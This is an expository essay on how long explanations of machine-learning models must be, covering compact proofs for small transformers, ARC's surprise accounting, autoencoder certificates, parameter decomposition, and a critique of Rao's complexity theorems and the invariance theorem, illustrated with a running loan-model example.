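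"Unexplained dimensions" are the free parameters in a proof that have to be filled in by observing the model. Shorter proofs tended to have fewer of them, which Gross and colleagues take as evidence that compact proofs require understanding. They also compared proofs of the same length. Among those that simplified the attention mechanism to a single direction, the bounds were tighter for transformers that the simplification fitted better.

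Proof length here is the number of operations a computer needs to check the bound. It leaves out the written argument, which is far shorter than the list of the model's parameters. The measure is therefore independent of the human audience, but it is a poor guide to how long a person would need to follow the proof.

The main obstacle was small errors that the explanation could not account for. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the attention mechanism's component matrices separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

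*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general test of how accurate and simple other methods' explanations are. It cites further work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, does not expect proofs to work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside that work, argues that proofs are too strict because they must rule out every accidental interaction between a network's parts. Proving that something has no structure is often very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random gives that estimate immediately.

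ARC therefore proposes heuristic explanations, which assume there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. Their conclusions may change when someone finds more structure. ARC's heuristic explanation of the small transformers gave estimates much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds were.

Surprise accounting is ARC's way to score such explanations:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

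The first term counts the things in the explanation that hold by chance, or its free parameters. The second measures how unlikely the phenomenon remains once the explanation is known. ARC compares the two terms to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, with the advantage that both terms are measured in bits.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true/false inputs. The circuit has two halves that receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. It looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. ARC explains this in stages:

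| What the explanation points out | Surprise of explanation | Surprise given explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| The AND and OR gates also follow a pattern | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely, so each output takes 1 bit to specify. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so knowing that the final gate is an OR reduces this to $\log_2(1/0.75) \approx 0.415$ bits for each TRUE output. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit.

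The NOT gates follow a pattern across the 15 pairs of corresponding positions in the two halves. In the first layer, exactly one position of each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. This pattern makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the probability of TRUE to 0.78125. But including the pattern adds 15 bits, so the total barely improves.

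Finally, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. Describing these seven pairs takes 7 bits. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, this means that one half always outputs the opposite of the other. One half must therefore output TRUE, so the final OR does too, and the remaining surprise is zero.

ARC likens the total to the Bayesian information criterion, a statistical score that combines a model's misfit with a penalty for its parameters. The total also resembles a two-part score, but the two can differ in what they require an explanation to cover. In the tree code from the loan example, a tree with a single leaf labelled TRUE takes 2 bits, and stating that there are no exceptions takes about 8 more. The result, about 10 bits, is lower than ARC's 23, but this surrogate only restates that the circuit always outputs TRUE. ARC wants to know why it does, and the extra bits in its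 total describe the circuit's internal structure.

Surprise also depends on a reference class, the set of things that could have happened instead. If each gate could have been any of four equally likely kinds instead of two, the full explanation would take 31 bits. The class is easy to choose for this circuit because ARC generated half of it by picking gates at random from a known set, but a trained network doesn't come with a list of alternatives.

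ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the phenomenon. If the two match, we have no reason to expect a better explanation. ARC expects that applying this to neural networks will require building the explanation during training. This leaves open which reference class to use for a network that someone else has already trained.

ARC's total surprise depends on the reader only if the reference class is whatever each reader expected beforehand, whereas surprise in the everyday sense depends on who hears something.

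### Certifying an autoencoder's fidelity

By 2026, researchers could give guarantees for models much larger than ARC's circuit or the small transformers, but these were statistical. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replace the activations at one layer of a language model with an autoencoder's reconstruction and run the rest of the model as usual. From the results on sample texts, they calculate an upper limit on the original model's average prediction loss, in bits per token. The limit rises if the reconstruction changes the model's predictions, or if new texts need features absent from an earlier calibration set.

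They call a certificate informative if this limit is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. With unlimited samples, the limit at layer 30 would be 7.17 bits. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 it would stay above 16.97, so no amount of data could certify those autoencoders. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only a fixed number of the strongest features, whether or not the autoencoder was trained that way, which may have contributed to the failures. The layers of GPT-2 Small differed much less.

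The threshold is low. The autoencoder at layer 20 passes, although the model's top prediction stays the same after the replacement only 36% of the time. At layer 30, the figure is 67%. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal explicitly do not address whether people can understand the features.

A stricter version of their certificate adds a penalty based on the number of possible feature sets of the same size as the one in use. The list of exceptions in the loan example involves the same kind of count. At layer 4, the set contains 72,752 of the dictionary's 131,072 features, and specifying it takes about 130,000 bits. At layer 30, the set contains 130,700 features, but specifying it takes only about 3,700 bits because the few missing features can be listed instead. A person who had to learn the features would still have more work at layer 30, because there are more of them.

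### Splitting a network's parameters into components

Researchers can also apply description length directly to a network's weights. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-part code in which the sender and receiver both know the network's architecture. A solution takes fewer bits to describe if it still works when the weights are imprecise. In tests on the Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, models with higher estimated complexity tended to tolerate less compression. This method measures the complexity of the network itself, and compressed weights are no easier to read than the original ones, so getting an explanation requires a further step.

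*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) tried to provide that step by dividing the weights into components that add up to the original network. Each input should need only a few components, and each component should be simple, meaning low in rank. A rank-1 matrix responds to one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output, and a higher-rank matrix combines several of these.

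If there are $C$ components and component $c$ has a total rank of $r_c$, the description length for one input is

$$\sum_{\text{active } c} \left(\alpha r_c + \log_2 C\right).$$

The term $\log_2 C$ is the number of bits needed to identify an active component, and $\alpha$ is the number of bits of precision for each unit of rank. Two rank-1 components that are always active together take fewer bits to describe as one component of rank 2, because only one component then has to be identified. If they are sometimes active separately, merging them wastes bits on the part that isn't needed.

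The value of $\alpha$ determines when merging is worthwhile. For example, if two of 1,024 components are equally common and $\alpha$ is 5 bits, merging them shortens the description once each is active in more than half of the cases where the other is. If $\alpha$ is 20 bits, the threshold is 80%. At $\alpha = 0$ everything merges back into the original network, and at very large values every component has rank 1. Braun and colleagues therefore treat $\alpha$ as a setting for the resolution of the explanation, but the formula does not determine which resolution suits a reader.

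Training cannot minimise this formula directly, so they used approximations, which recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models with small errors. A successor later in 2025, stochastic parameter decomposition, scaled better, but nobody had yet applied it to a whole language model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then decomposed one with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they describe as still small. As a demonstration, they changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing one component by hand.

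Bushnaq and colleagues' method also guards against decompositions that are short but spurious. A decomposition could have a separate component for every training input, each chosen to reproduce the network's output exactly. Each input would then need only one component, but the components would reveal nothing about how the network works. To exclude such lookup tables, the method requires that the components an input does not need can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. During training, an adversarial search looks for the combinations that change the output most.

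The decomposition only partly meets this requirement. Its predictions differed from the original ones by 0.83 after 20 steps of search and by 40.2 after 320 steps, on a scale where zero means no difference.

Bushnaq and colleagues also question whether they are shortening the right description. They look for a short list of the parameters used on each input, but ultimately want a short description of the computation those parameters carry out. They consider the first only a proxy for the second, and say they have no general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

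They also don't know how robust a decomposition should be. If it isn't robust enough, explanations of single inputs don't combine into an explanation of the whole model. Requiring too much robustness can rule out short descriptions that seem perfectly good, because the search exploits tiny effects that would almost never matter. They suggest basing the choice on which components people will realistically want to remove and which inputs they care about, which makes it depend on the audience's purpose. Someone who only wants to study how the model closes brackets could accept a less robust decomposition than someone who plans to edit its weights.

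## What has been proved about short explanations

The description lengths so far are for explanations that somebody found, and shorter ones might exist. Showing that no short explanation exists requires a proof that covers every possible surrogate. Rao offers a series of such theorems, and three papers from 2026 add others. Some of the results are true by definition. A few of Rao's are wrong as stated, though a weaker version is usually true.

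### Exact explanations

Rao proves that the least complex explanation with no error is exactly as complex as the model ($\kappa_f(0) = K(f)$). He also proves a "complexity gap theorem", which states that a surrogate must disagree with the model on at least one input if its complexity is below the model's by more than some constant.

Both results follow from his definitions. He treats a model as a function, so only its outputs count, and $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces them. A surrogate that agrees with the model on every input is therefore the same function and has the same shortest program, so the theorem holds even without the constant.

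The theorem compares an explanation with the shortest program equivalent to the model, which may be far shorter than the file the developer stores. If a billion-parameter network computed only the lender's two-out-of-three rule, five questions would explain it exactly. The theorem does not show which real networks are this simple.

Rao then shows that if a surrogate is too short, its worst-case error is at least the smallest possible gap between two different outputs. For yes/no verdicts, this adds nothing to the earlier result that the surrogate gets somebody wrong. If the output is a number, such as a probability of default, two outputs can be arbitrarily close, so the guaranteed minimum error is zero. The bound is also the same whether the surrogate is slightly too short or a million bits too short.

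Another theorem concerns diminishing returns for smooth models. Beyond some length, each extra bit reduces the error by no more than the previous bit did. This is trivially true because a surrogate allowed $K(f)$ bits already has zero error. The theorem does not describe how the error falls before that point, which someone choosing an explanation would want to know.

### Inputs that never occur

Rao also claims that every surrogate simpler than the model has a positive average error. The claim holds if there are finitely many possible inputs and each has some chance of occurring, but it fails if the model's complexity lies in inputs that have no chance of occurring.

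Suppose the lender's model has an eleventh attribute, which records whether the applicant is a minor. For adults, the model follows the two-out-of-three rule without exceptions. For minors, a coin toss decided each of the 1,024 verdicts. No minor ever applies. A five-question tree that ignores age takes about 34 bits and is right about every actual applicant, so its average error is zero. But a program that reproduces the whole model almost certainly needs about 1,000 bits, nearly all of them to encode the verdicts for minors.

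The proof goes wrong in this case. Rao makes a simpler model by replacing the original model's outputs on the impossible inputs with simple ones. He then argues that a description of the simpler model plus a list of corrections would be shorter than the shortest description of the original, which is a contradiction. But he doesn't count the length of the corrections, which take 1,024 bits in the example, enough to remove the contradiction.

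The claim about worst-case error still holds. For average error, the corrected claim is that a perfect score requires as many bits as the simplest function that agrees with the model on all inputs that can occur.

### Verdicts decided by coin tosses

Suppose that coin tosses decide all of a model's verdicts. With $n$ yes/no features, a table of the verdicts takes $2^n$ bits, one for each combination of features. Rao claims that, with probability at least $1 - 2^{-n}$, every surrogate of up to $2^n - n$ bits, less a constant, is wrong on at least a quarter of the combinations. With ten features, the table takes 1,024 bits, and the claim would cover surrogates of up to 1,014 bits, less the constant.

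A much shorter surrogate does better. It stores 614 of the 1,024 verdicts and gives the other 410 applicants the same answer, whichever is right more often. It makes at most 205 errors, or 20% of the total. It takes 615 bits plus a fixed number for the instructions, which becomes negligible as the table grows. The claim therefore fails at about 60% of full length.

Rao's proof uses a union bound, which adds up the chances that each possible surrogate succeeds. Any one surrogate has a chance of at most $e^{-2^n/8}$, or about $2^{-0.18 \times 2^n}$, of matching three quarters of the coin tosses. There are fewer than $2^{k+1}$ surrogates of at most $k$ bits, so the chance that any of them succeeds is less than

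$$2^{\,k+1-0.18 \times 2^n}.$$

This bound is tiny as long as $k$ is comfortably below 18% of $2^n$. With ten inputs, the argument works up to 173 bits. Near full length, the exponent is a large positive number, and bounding a probability by $2^{800}$ does not restrict it. Rao asserts that the shrinking factor outweighs the growing number of surrogates, but the number of surrogates grows faster.

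A better proof could not raise the limit much. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with messages that may contain some errors, gives the number of bits needed per coin toss if a quarter of the tosses may be wrong:

$$1 - H(1/4) \approx 1 - 0.811 = 0.189.$$

A programmer can reach this figure with a codebook, a list of tables chosen so that every possible table differs from one of them in at most a quarter of its entries. A short program can construct the codebook, so the surrogate needs only that program and the number of the closest table in the list. For large tables, every model with yes/no verdicts has a surrogate of about 19% of full length that matches it on at least three quarters of inputs.

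For almost every table of verdicts, any surrogate shorter than about 18% of the table's length is right at most three quarters of the time. But this result describes tables picked at random, and trained models are not picked at random. The lender's original model, for example, has a tree that is 3% of full length and right 96.9% of the time. Rao suggests that complex AI systems may resemble random functions in some regions of their inputs, but this would have to be shown for each system.

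### Smooth models with many inputs

Many models are smooth, in the sense that a small change in the inputs cannot change the output very much. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. For such functions with $d$ inputs, each between 0 and 1, Rao proves that

$$\kappa_f(\delta) = O\left(\left(\frac{L}{\delta}\right)^d \log \frac{L}{\delta}\right).$$

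The explanation behind this formula is a grid that divides the input space into small cubes and stores one output for each. With ten divisions per input, there are 100 cubes for two inputs and 10 billion for ten inputs.

Rao concludes that explanations of smooth models become exponentially longer as the number of inputs grows, but an upper bound cannot show this. It only guarantees that no explanation needs more bits than the grid takes. For example, a model that returns its first input and ignores the others is smooth, and one line explains it however many inputs there are.

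Rao's lower bound is supposed to close this gap. It states that for any $L$-Lipschitz model, every surrogate of at most $k$ bits has a worst-case error of at least roughly $L \cdot 2^{-k/d}$. The one-line model is a counterexample, since a one-line surrogate reproduces it without error. Rao mistakenly treats the number of programs of at most $k$ bits as a limit on how many different outputs a single program can produce, but one short program can return a different output for every input.

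Counting programs gives a valid lower bound, but only for the hardest models. With $L = 1$, the input space can be divided into $10^d$ equal cubes, and a function can have either a bump of height 0.05 or a dip of the same depth in the middle of each cube. This gives $2^{10^d}$ functions, any two of which differ by 0.1 at the centre of some cube. No surrogate can be less than 0.05 away from both, so each function needs a different surrogate to achieve that accuracy. Since fewer than $2^{10^d}$ programs are shorter than $10^d$ bits, at least one of these functions needs a surrogate of $10^d$ bits or more. That is 100 bits with two inputs and 10 billion with ten.

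*Description Complexity Bounds for Analytic Approximations of Lipschitz Functions* (2026) also derives lower bounds by counting. These bounds hold for any decoder because they depend only on the number of bit strings of each length. A different description language can therefore change which smooth functions are hardest to describe, but it cannot make all of them easy to describe.

Rao argues that local explanations avoid the exponential growth because a surrogate needs only about $\log(Lr/\delta)$ bits within a radius $r$ of one input. His argument works if the region is so small that the output changes by no more than $\delta$, because a single number then describes the output. For larger regions, he again divides the space into cells, but he counts only the bits for locating a cell and omits those for storing the cells' outputs. Bumps and dips fit into these regions too, so the hardest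 models still need exponentially long explanations there.

### Performance and the length of a faithful explanation

All these theorems are about imitating a model, whether or not the model is any good. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in performance. They prove that four things cannot all hold at once:

- The task is complex.
- The AI performs well at it.
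- The explanation is short enough for people to interpret.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

The paper calls this a quadrilemma. An explanation is "completely faithful" if a fixed program, the interpretation function, can calculate the AI's output probabilities from it to any desired precision. The definition covers language models and image generators, which may give different outputs for the same input.

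They measure performance by perplexity, which is $1/Q(y \mid x)$, where $Q(y \mid x)$ is the probability the AI gives to the right output $y$ for the input $x$. Its logarithm is a number of bits, and lower is better. If $\ell$ is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of what the AI does with $x$, then

$$-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) + \ell + 2\log_2(\ell + 1) \ge C(y \mid x) + c.$$

Here $C(y \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$, and $c$ is a constant that does not depend on the AI, the input or the output.

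The proof constructs a two-part message. The first part is the explanation, from which the AI's probabilities can be calculated. The second is about $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ bits that use those probabilities to pick out the right output. Together they form a program that produces $y$ from $x$, so their combined length cannot be less than that of the shortest such program. The logarithmic term accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends. The message resembles a surrogate plus its residual, but this residual corrects the AI's guesses about the right answer rather than a surrogate's imitation of the AI.

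Suppose the right answer to a question takes 10,000 bits to produce, and the AI gives it a probability of $2^{-2000}$. A faithful explanation of the AI's behaviour on that question then needs at least 8,000 bits, ignoring the small terms. At seven bits per character, that is about 1,140 characters, or one long paragraph.

The bound is never much higher than the length of the answer, because a program can always produce an answer by quoting it. Anyone able to read the answer could therefore read an explanation of the minimum length. Suzuki and Wang extend the result to global explanations by noting that a global explanation must be about as long as the longest local one, which is subject to the same limit. Applying the argument to a long list of questions at once would give a higher bound for a global explanation, because the answers together can be far more complex than any one of them.

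It also matters whether "the AI performs well" means that its perplexity is low or that it is as low as possible. If the task is to predict 1,000 coin tosses, the best possible AI gives every sequence the same probability. Its log perplexity is 1,000 bits, and "all sequences are equally likely" explains it completely. The best possible AI for a complex task can therefore have a short, faithful explanation. This is consistent with the inequality only because unavoidable uncertainty counts as poor performance in the inequality.

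The theorem has more force when the right answers are complex but predictable. Suzuki and Wang give the example of a task whose right answer is always the same long random string. A good AI for this task must contain the string, and so must any faithful explanation of that AI. Real tasks that require many specific facts may be similar. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that calculating the complexity of a real task is practically impossible, and they only hypothesize that no short program performs these tasks well. They support the hypothesis by pointing out that text generation did not work well until large language models.

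They also answer the objection that a long explanation can be easy to understand if it is regular, such as "01" written a million times. They reply that a one-line program prints the same text, so where no short explanation exists, no long but regular one can exist either. This is right, up to the constant number of bits needed to run the program. They do not claim that a short explanation is always interpretable.

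The theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, so it does not apply to a surrogate that is right 99% of the time. Suzuki and Wang list this as a limitation. They conclude that researchers should aim to explain the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use, and they advise regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

### Counting everything an explanation needs

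An explanation often relies on things that nobody includes in its length. *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), deals with explanations that must stand alone. Such an explanation has to take inputs, produce outputs and be open to checking by someone without the original model. The paper therefore counts a full package, which includes the following parts as well as the visible rule:

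- decoders and adapters, which translate inputs and outputs into the terms the rule uses
- selectors, which determine where a local rule applies
- corrections for cases the rule gets wrong
- a certificate that allows someone to check the package.

The behaviour to explain is a finite record of inputs and outputs. The paper's main theorem is that any exact package of this kind can be turned into a simulator that reproduces the record. The package can therefore be shorter than the shortest program that reproduces the record by at most a constant. The reasoning is close to Rao's for exact explanations, but a finite record leaves out inputs that never occur.

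In the loan model, the five-question tree is only 14% of the package, and the list of exceptions is the rest. Even this figure assumes that someone has already turned each application form into ten yes/no attributes.

A local rule can look even shorter. Among applicants with a high income, no missed payments and a guarantor, "approve everyone" is right in 124 of 128 cases and takes 2 bits in the tree code. Specifying this group means naming three of the ten attributes and a value for each, which takes about 13 bits. Correcting the four errors takes another 30 bits. According to the ICML paper, local and approximate explanations save bits only when the selector, the set of disagreements or the adapter is simple. The loan model's exceptions are scattered, so listing them takes many bits.

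The same accounting changes the results for sparse autoencoders. The score for the GPT-2 autoencoder left out its decoder, but a stand-alone package must include the whole decoder and whatever turns the reconstructed activations into the model's predictions. The ICML paper, which recommends that researchers report "the whole ledger", tested a variety of models and found large gaps between the size of the visible explanation and its size with the omitted parts restored.

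Whether someone needs the list of exceptions depends on whether they have access to the black-box model. A lender that still runs the model can look up its decision on any applicant, so it doesn't need the list, but an outside auditor without access does.

The certificate may depend on the audience too. If a fixed program checks it, its length is the same for everyone. But *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines a claim about a model as verifiable if the intended audience accepts some method of checking it as adequate. The method could be a mathematical proof, an experiment, a logical deduction or a computation. By that definition, a mathematician and a loan officer might need different certificates for the same rule, so the length of the package could change with the reader.

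### A cap on program length as a legal standard

Rao applies his results to regulation in a "regulatory impossibility" theorem, which states that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible explanation error. In the proof, an explanation is interpretable by humans if its Kolmogorov complexity is at most $k_{\text{human}}$, and unrestricted capabilities mean that the model's complexity can be arbitrarily large.

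If a model's complexity exceeds $k_{\text{human}}$, no explanation within that limit is exact. Rao adds that the error is no longer negligible once the model is complex enough. This does not follow, because he relies on a bound derived from the smallest gap between two outputs, and that gap is unrelated to the model's complexity.

A very complex model can have a short explanation with negligible error. For example, a model could calculate credit scores with a simple formula and then add 0.0001 to some applicants' scores, according to a table of coin tosses. A bigger table would make the model more complex, without limit, but the formula alone would still be within 0.0001 of every score.

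Complexity is also a poor measure of capability. A program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible continuation would take only a few pages of code, though no computer could finish running it. A large table of coin tosses is far more complex and does nothing useful. Low complexity doesn't make a program interpretable either, since someone could understand every line of the chess program and still have no idea why a particular move is best.

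A weaker theorem still holds. For any limit on length and any tolerated error rate below one half, some yes/no model has no explanation that meets both limits. One example is a model that reads its answers from a large enough table of coin tosses. A law that allowed every conceivable model and required such an explanation for each would therefore be impossible to satisfy. But a regulator who examines one model at a time may well find a capable model with a short and accurate explanation.

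Rao also points out that a requirement of at most $k$ bits and an error of at most $\delta$ is infeasible for a model $f$ if $k < \kappa_f(\delta)$. This is true by definition but hard to apply, because nobody can calculate $\kappa_f(\delta)$ in general. A developer can prove that a requirement is feasible by producing a surrogate that meets it. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the requirement is infeasible, unless the regulator restricts the code, for example to small decision trees, so that it is possible to check every candidate.

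Rao suggests that existing rules may already be contradictory. He cites Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which he says requires "sufficient transparency" and explanations that let users "interpret the system's output". The theorem cannot establish a contradiction here, because these phrases set no limit on length or error, and a user can interpret one output without a surrogate for the whole model. Rao has a stronger objection to demands for "full explainability" that do not mention error. If "full" means no error, the explanation has to be as complex as the model.

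### Where a reader enters

None of the valid proofs about length depends on who reads the explanation. $K(f)$, the number of programs shorter than $k$ bits, and the code that links perplexity to explanation length are the same whether the reader is the loan officer or the applicant. The reader becomes relevant when someone chooses a maximum number of bits and declares that any longer explanation is not interpretable.

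Rao gives no value for $k_{\text{human}}$. Suzuki and Wang offer two rough limits, one on reading and one on memory. A person reading English at 238 words per minute, day and night, would read about 4 billion bits in a year, while a model with 1 billion parameters takes up 16 billion bits at standard precision. The record for memorising digits of π is 70,000, or about 233,000 bits. These figures rule out a list of weights as an explanation for people, but they leave a wide range undecided. Reading a million bits would take a little over two hours, but that is about four times what the record holder memorised. A computer can load 16 billion bits in seconds, so the same list of weights would pass a reading limit set for a machine.

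Rao proposes "purpose-specific" requirements, in which each purpose of an explanation has its own set of relevant inputs, tolerated error, acceptable class of surrogates and maximum length. He reasons that a regulator auditing a model may need a different explanation from someone affected by its decisions. The theorems apply once these four settings are fixed, but they do not cover how to choose them for a particular reader.

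Suzuki and Wang's constant $c$ can also hide a reader's knowledge, because it depends on the interpretation function, which represents the receiver, though not on the AI. If that function already contained all the weights of one particular language model, the model's name would be a completely faithful explanation only a few characters long. The inequality would still hold, but only because $c$ would be negative, with a magnitude of billions of bits.

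## How the choice of description language changes the score

The lender's five-question tree takes 34 bits in the tree code but would take a different number in another language. People who regard description length as objective usually respond with the invariance theorem, which limits how much the choice of language can change the length.

### The invariance theorem

The theorem states that for any two universal languages $A$ and $B$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every object $x$,

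$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le c.$$

Here $K_A(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ in language $A$. The constant depends on the two languages but not on $x$. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each found this result in the 1960s, according to Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*

The proof is short. Take the shortest program for $x$ in language $A$. Someone can write an interpreter for $A$ in language $B$, meaning a $B$ program that reads $A$ programs and carries them out. The interpreter followed by the $A$ program is then a $B$ program that produces $x$. If the interpreter takes $s$ bits, including a few to mark where it ends, then

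$$K_B(x) \le K_A(x) + s.$$

An interpreter in the other direction, of length $t$, gives $K_A(x) \le K_B(x) + t$. The constant $c$ is the larger of $s$ and $t$. Neither $s$ nor $t$ depends on $x$, because each interpreter works for every program.

The theorem applies only if each language can run the other's programs with a fixed prefix added and no other changes. A language that makes programmers type every bit twice can still compute anything, but all its programs are twice as long, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

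Research on Kolmogorov complexity supports the view that the score can be objective. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, calls this complexity universal because any universal computer gives roughly the same value. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains that the values are close in the sense that, for any two fixed languages, the complexities per symbol converge as sequences get longer. Kolmogorov thought that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* was, for practical purposes, uniquely defined.

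### An added constant, not a factor

Rao proves the theorem correctly but then says it shows that the choice of computer changes complexity "only by a constant factor", which becomes negligible for complex functions. The constant in the theorem is added, though it is often mistaken for a factor. A factor of two would turn a million bits into two million and would never become negligible, however complex the function. An added constant of 2,000 bits would turn a million bits into 1,002,000, a change of 0.2%.

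Constant factors arise when people count symbols instead of bits. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff point out that programs written in octal have a third as many symbols as the same programs in binary. Multiplying the number of symbols by the logarithm of the alphabet's size removes this factor, leaving only the added constant.

Adding the same 2,000 bits to the 34-bit loan tree would make it 2,034 bits long, about sixty times its original length. Rao's black box may well be complex enough to make the constant negligible, but a surrogate usually isn't, because it is meant to be short.

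The constant $c$ also affects Rao's definition of interpretability, which covers every function that can be described in at most $k$ bits. A function that qualifies in one language may need up to $k + c$ bits in another. If $k$ is 34 and $c$ is 2,000, nearly every function that qualifies in either language could fail to qualify in the other.

The constant has no general upper limit. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) compares it to the length of a compiler and warns that it can have a very large effect on short strings. *LT^2C^2* (2013) notes that any given sequence has the lowest possible complexity on some machine. Conversely, *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a universal machine built so that a string of zeros is more complex than any other string of the same length.

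Ordinary differences in vocabulary have the same effect as these machines. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares a program that prints zeros forever with one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever. The first is shorter in Python, but the second is shorter in a "gruesome" language whose basic operations suit its pattern. Which pattern counts as simpler therefore depends on the language's primitive operations.

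Sterkenburg's point about convergence depends on choosing the languages before the sequence. He writes that if someone starts with a particular sequence and then picks two languages, the difference in complexity "can be literally anything". Scoring an explanation is normally like starting with a particular sequence, because there is one surrogate and its length does not grow.

The theorem also does not apply to the codes that people can use. As attributes are added, the rule about an even number of yes answers still fits on about one line of a program, but its exact decision tree roughly doubles in size with each added attribute, so the gap between the two languages grows without limit.

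Neth finds the same difficulty in Solomonoff prediction, which gives higher probability to sequences that shorter programs can produce. Its supporters defend its objectivity by showing that different languages lead to the same predictions in the long run, and its usefulness by pointing to computable approximations. But two computable approximations may disagree forever, so supporters can't rely on both defences at once. Someone who scores explanations has a similar choice between Kolmogorov complexity, which has an invariance theorem but can't be computed, and restricted codes, which give actual numbers but have no such theorem.

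### One word for the loan policy

Suppose the lender has eight named standard policies, and the two-out-of-three rule is one of them. A new code starts with one bit that indicates whether a name or a tree follows. A name takes three more bits, and a tree takes as many as before.

| Tree | Length, tree code | Length, code with names | Total, tree code | Total, code with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
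| One question | 8.3 bits | 9.3 bits | 868.3 bits | 869.3 bits |
| Five questions | 33.6 bits | 4.0 bits | 245.2 bits | 215.6 bits |
| 191 questions | 1,209.5 bits | 1,210.5 bits | 1,219.5 bits | 1,220.5 bits |

The five-question tree's total falls by only 12%, and the three totals stay in the same order. Most of the tree's total is the residual, which remains at 211.6 bits because knowing the policy's name does not help identify the 32 applicants for whom the model departs from it. Picking out those exceptions takes about 202 of those bits.

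The surrogate shrinks by 88%, from five questions to a single name. The five-question tree used to be about four times as long as the one-question tree and is now less than half as long. Meeting a 5% error tolerance used to take 34 bits and now takes 4. An auditor who looked only at totals would conclude that the language hardly matters, even though the part a person reads is much shorter.

The example is a small version of the invariance theorem. If none of the eight policies is longer than this one, switching codes lengthens any tree by at most 1 bit and shortens it by at most 30 bits. The 30-bit limit is the same for every tree, but it is almost the whole length of this one.

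The name saves bits only if the receiver knows what it means. A loan officer who applies the policy can reconstruct all five questions from the name. An applicant who has never heard of the policy needs the whole tree spelled out, which takes the original 34 bits. The code with names therefore works only for receivers who already know the policy, even though the formula doesn't mention the receiver.

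### Counting from what the receiver already knows

Conditional complexity makes this dependence explicit. The conditional complexity of $x$ given $y$, written $K(x \mid y)$, is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ when the computer also has $y$ as input. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* describes $y$ as a read-only tape that is in the machine from the start. If $y$ contains everything the receiver knows, $K(x \mid y)$ is the number of bits she still needs to produce $x$.

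Supplying $y$ has the same effect as building it into the computer, so each $y$ defines its own language. Conversely, a receiver whose inputs include an interpreter for some language can use any program in that language, plus a short instruction to run it. Choosing a language is therefore closely related to choosing what a receiver knows.

We can see this with three receivers of the loan surrogate, again with simple codes in place of Kolmogorov complexity:

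- An applicant who knows only the list of ten attributes needs 33.6 bits.
- An applicant who also knows that only income, missed payments and a guarantor matter needs 24.9 bits, because each question now picks from three attributes instead of ten.
- A loan officer who knows the names of the eight policies needs 4 bits.

All three need the same residual, since none of them knows the exceptions.

A receiver's knowledge also affects which explanation she finds simplest. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) imagine two people who walk past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3. Both prefer simple explanations, but one has already seen that the next house is number 5, so he is more inclined to think that the street uses prime numbers.

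A code can represent expectations as well as facts. Sterkenburg stresses that whether something is compressible depends on the code, just as whether it is probable depends on the probability distribution. A 4-bit name suits someone who thought there was a 1 in 16 chance that the lender used this policy. The reference class in ARC's surprise accounting involves the same kind of choice.

*The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) states that the invariance theorem holds for conditional complexity too, but this only means that the choice of computer matters little once $y$ is fixed. It does not limit the effect of changing $y$. If $a$ and $b$ are what two receivers know, the relevant inequality is

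$$K(x \mid a) \le K(x \mid b) + K(b \mid a) + c.$$

The first receiver can always reconstruct what the second knows and then use the second's explanation. The constant $c$ covers the instructions for this. The term $K(b \mid a)$ is the information the second receiver has and the first lacks, which could fill a textbook. A 500-page textbook with 3,000 characters per page takes 12 million bits at eight bits per character. Compression would reduce that, but almost certainly not to the size of a loan rule.

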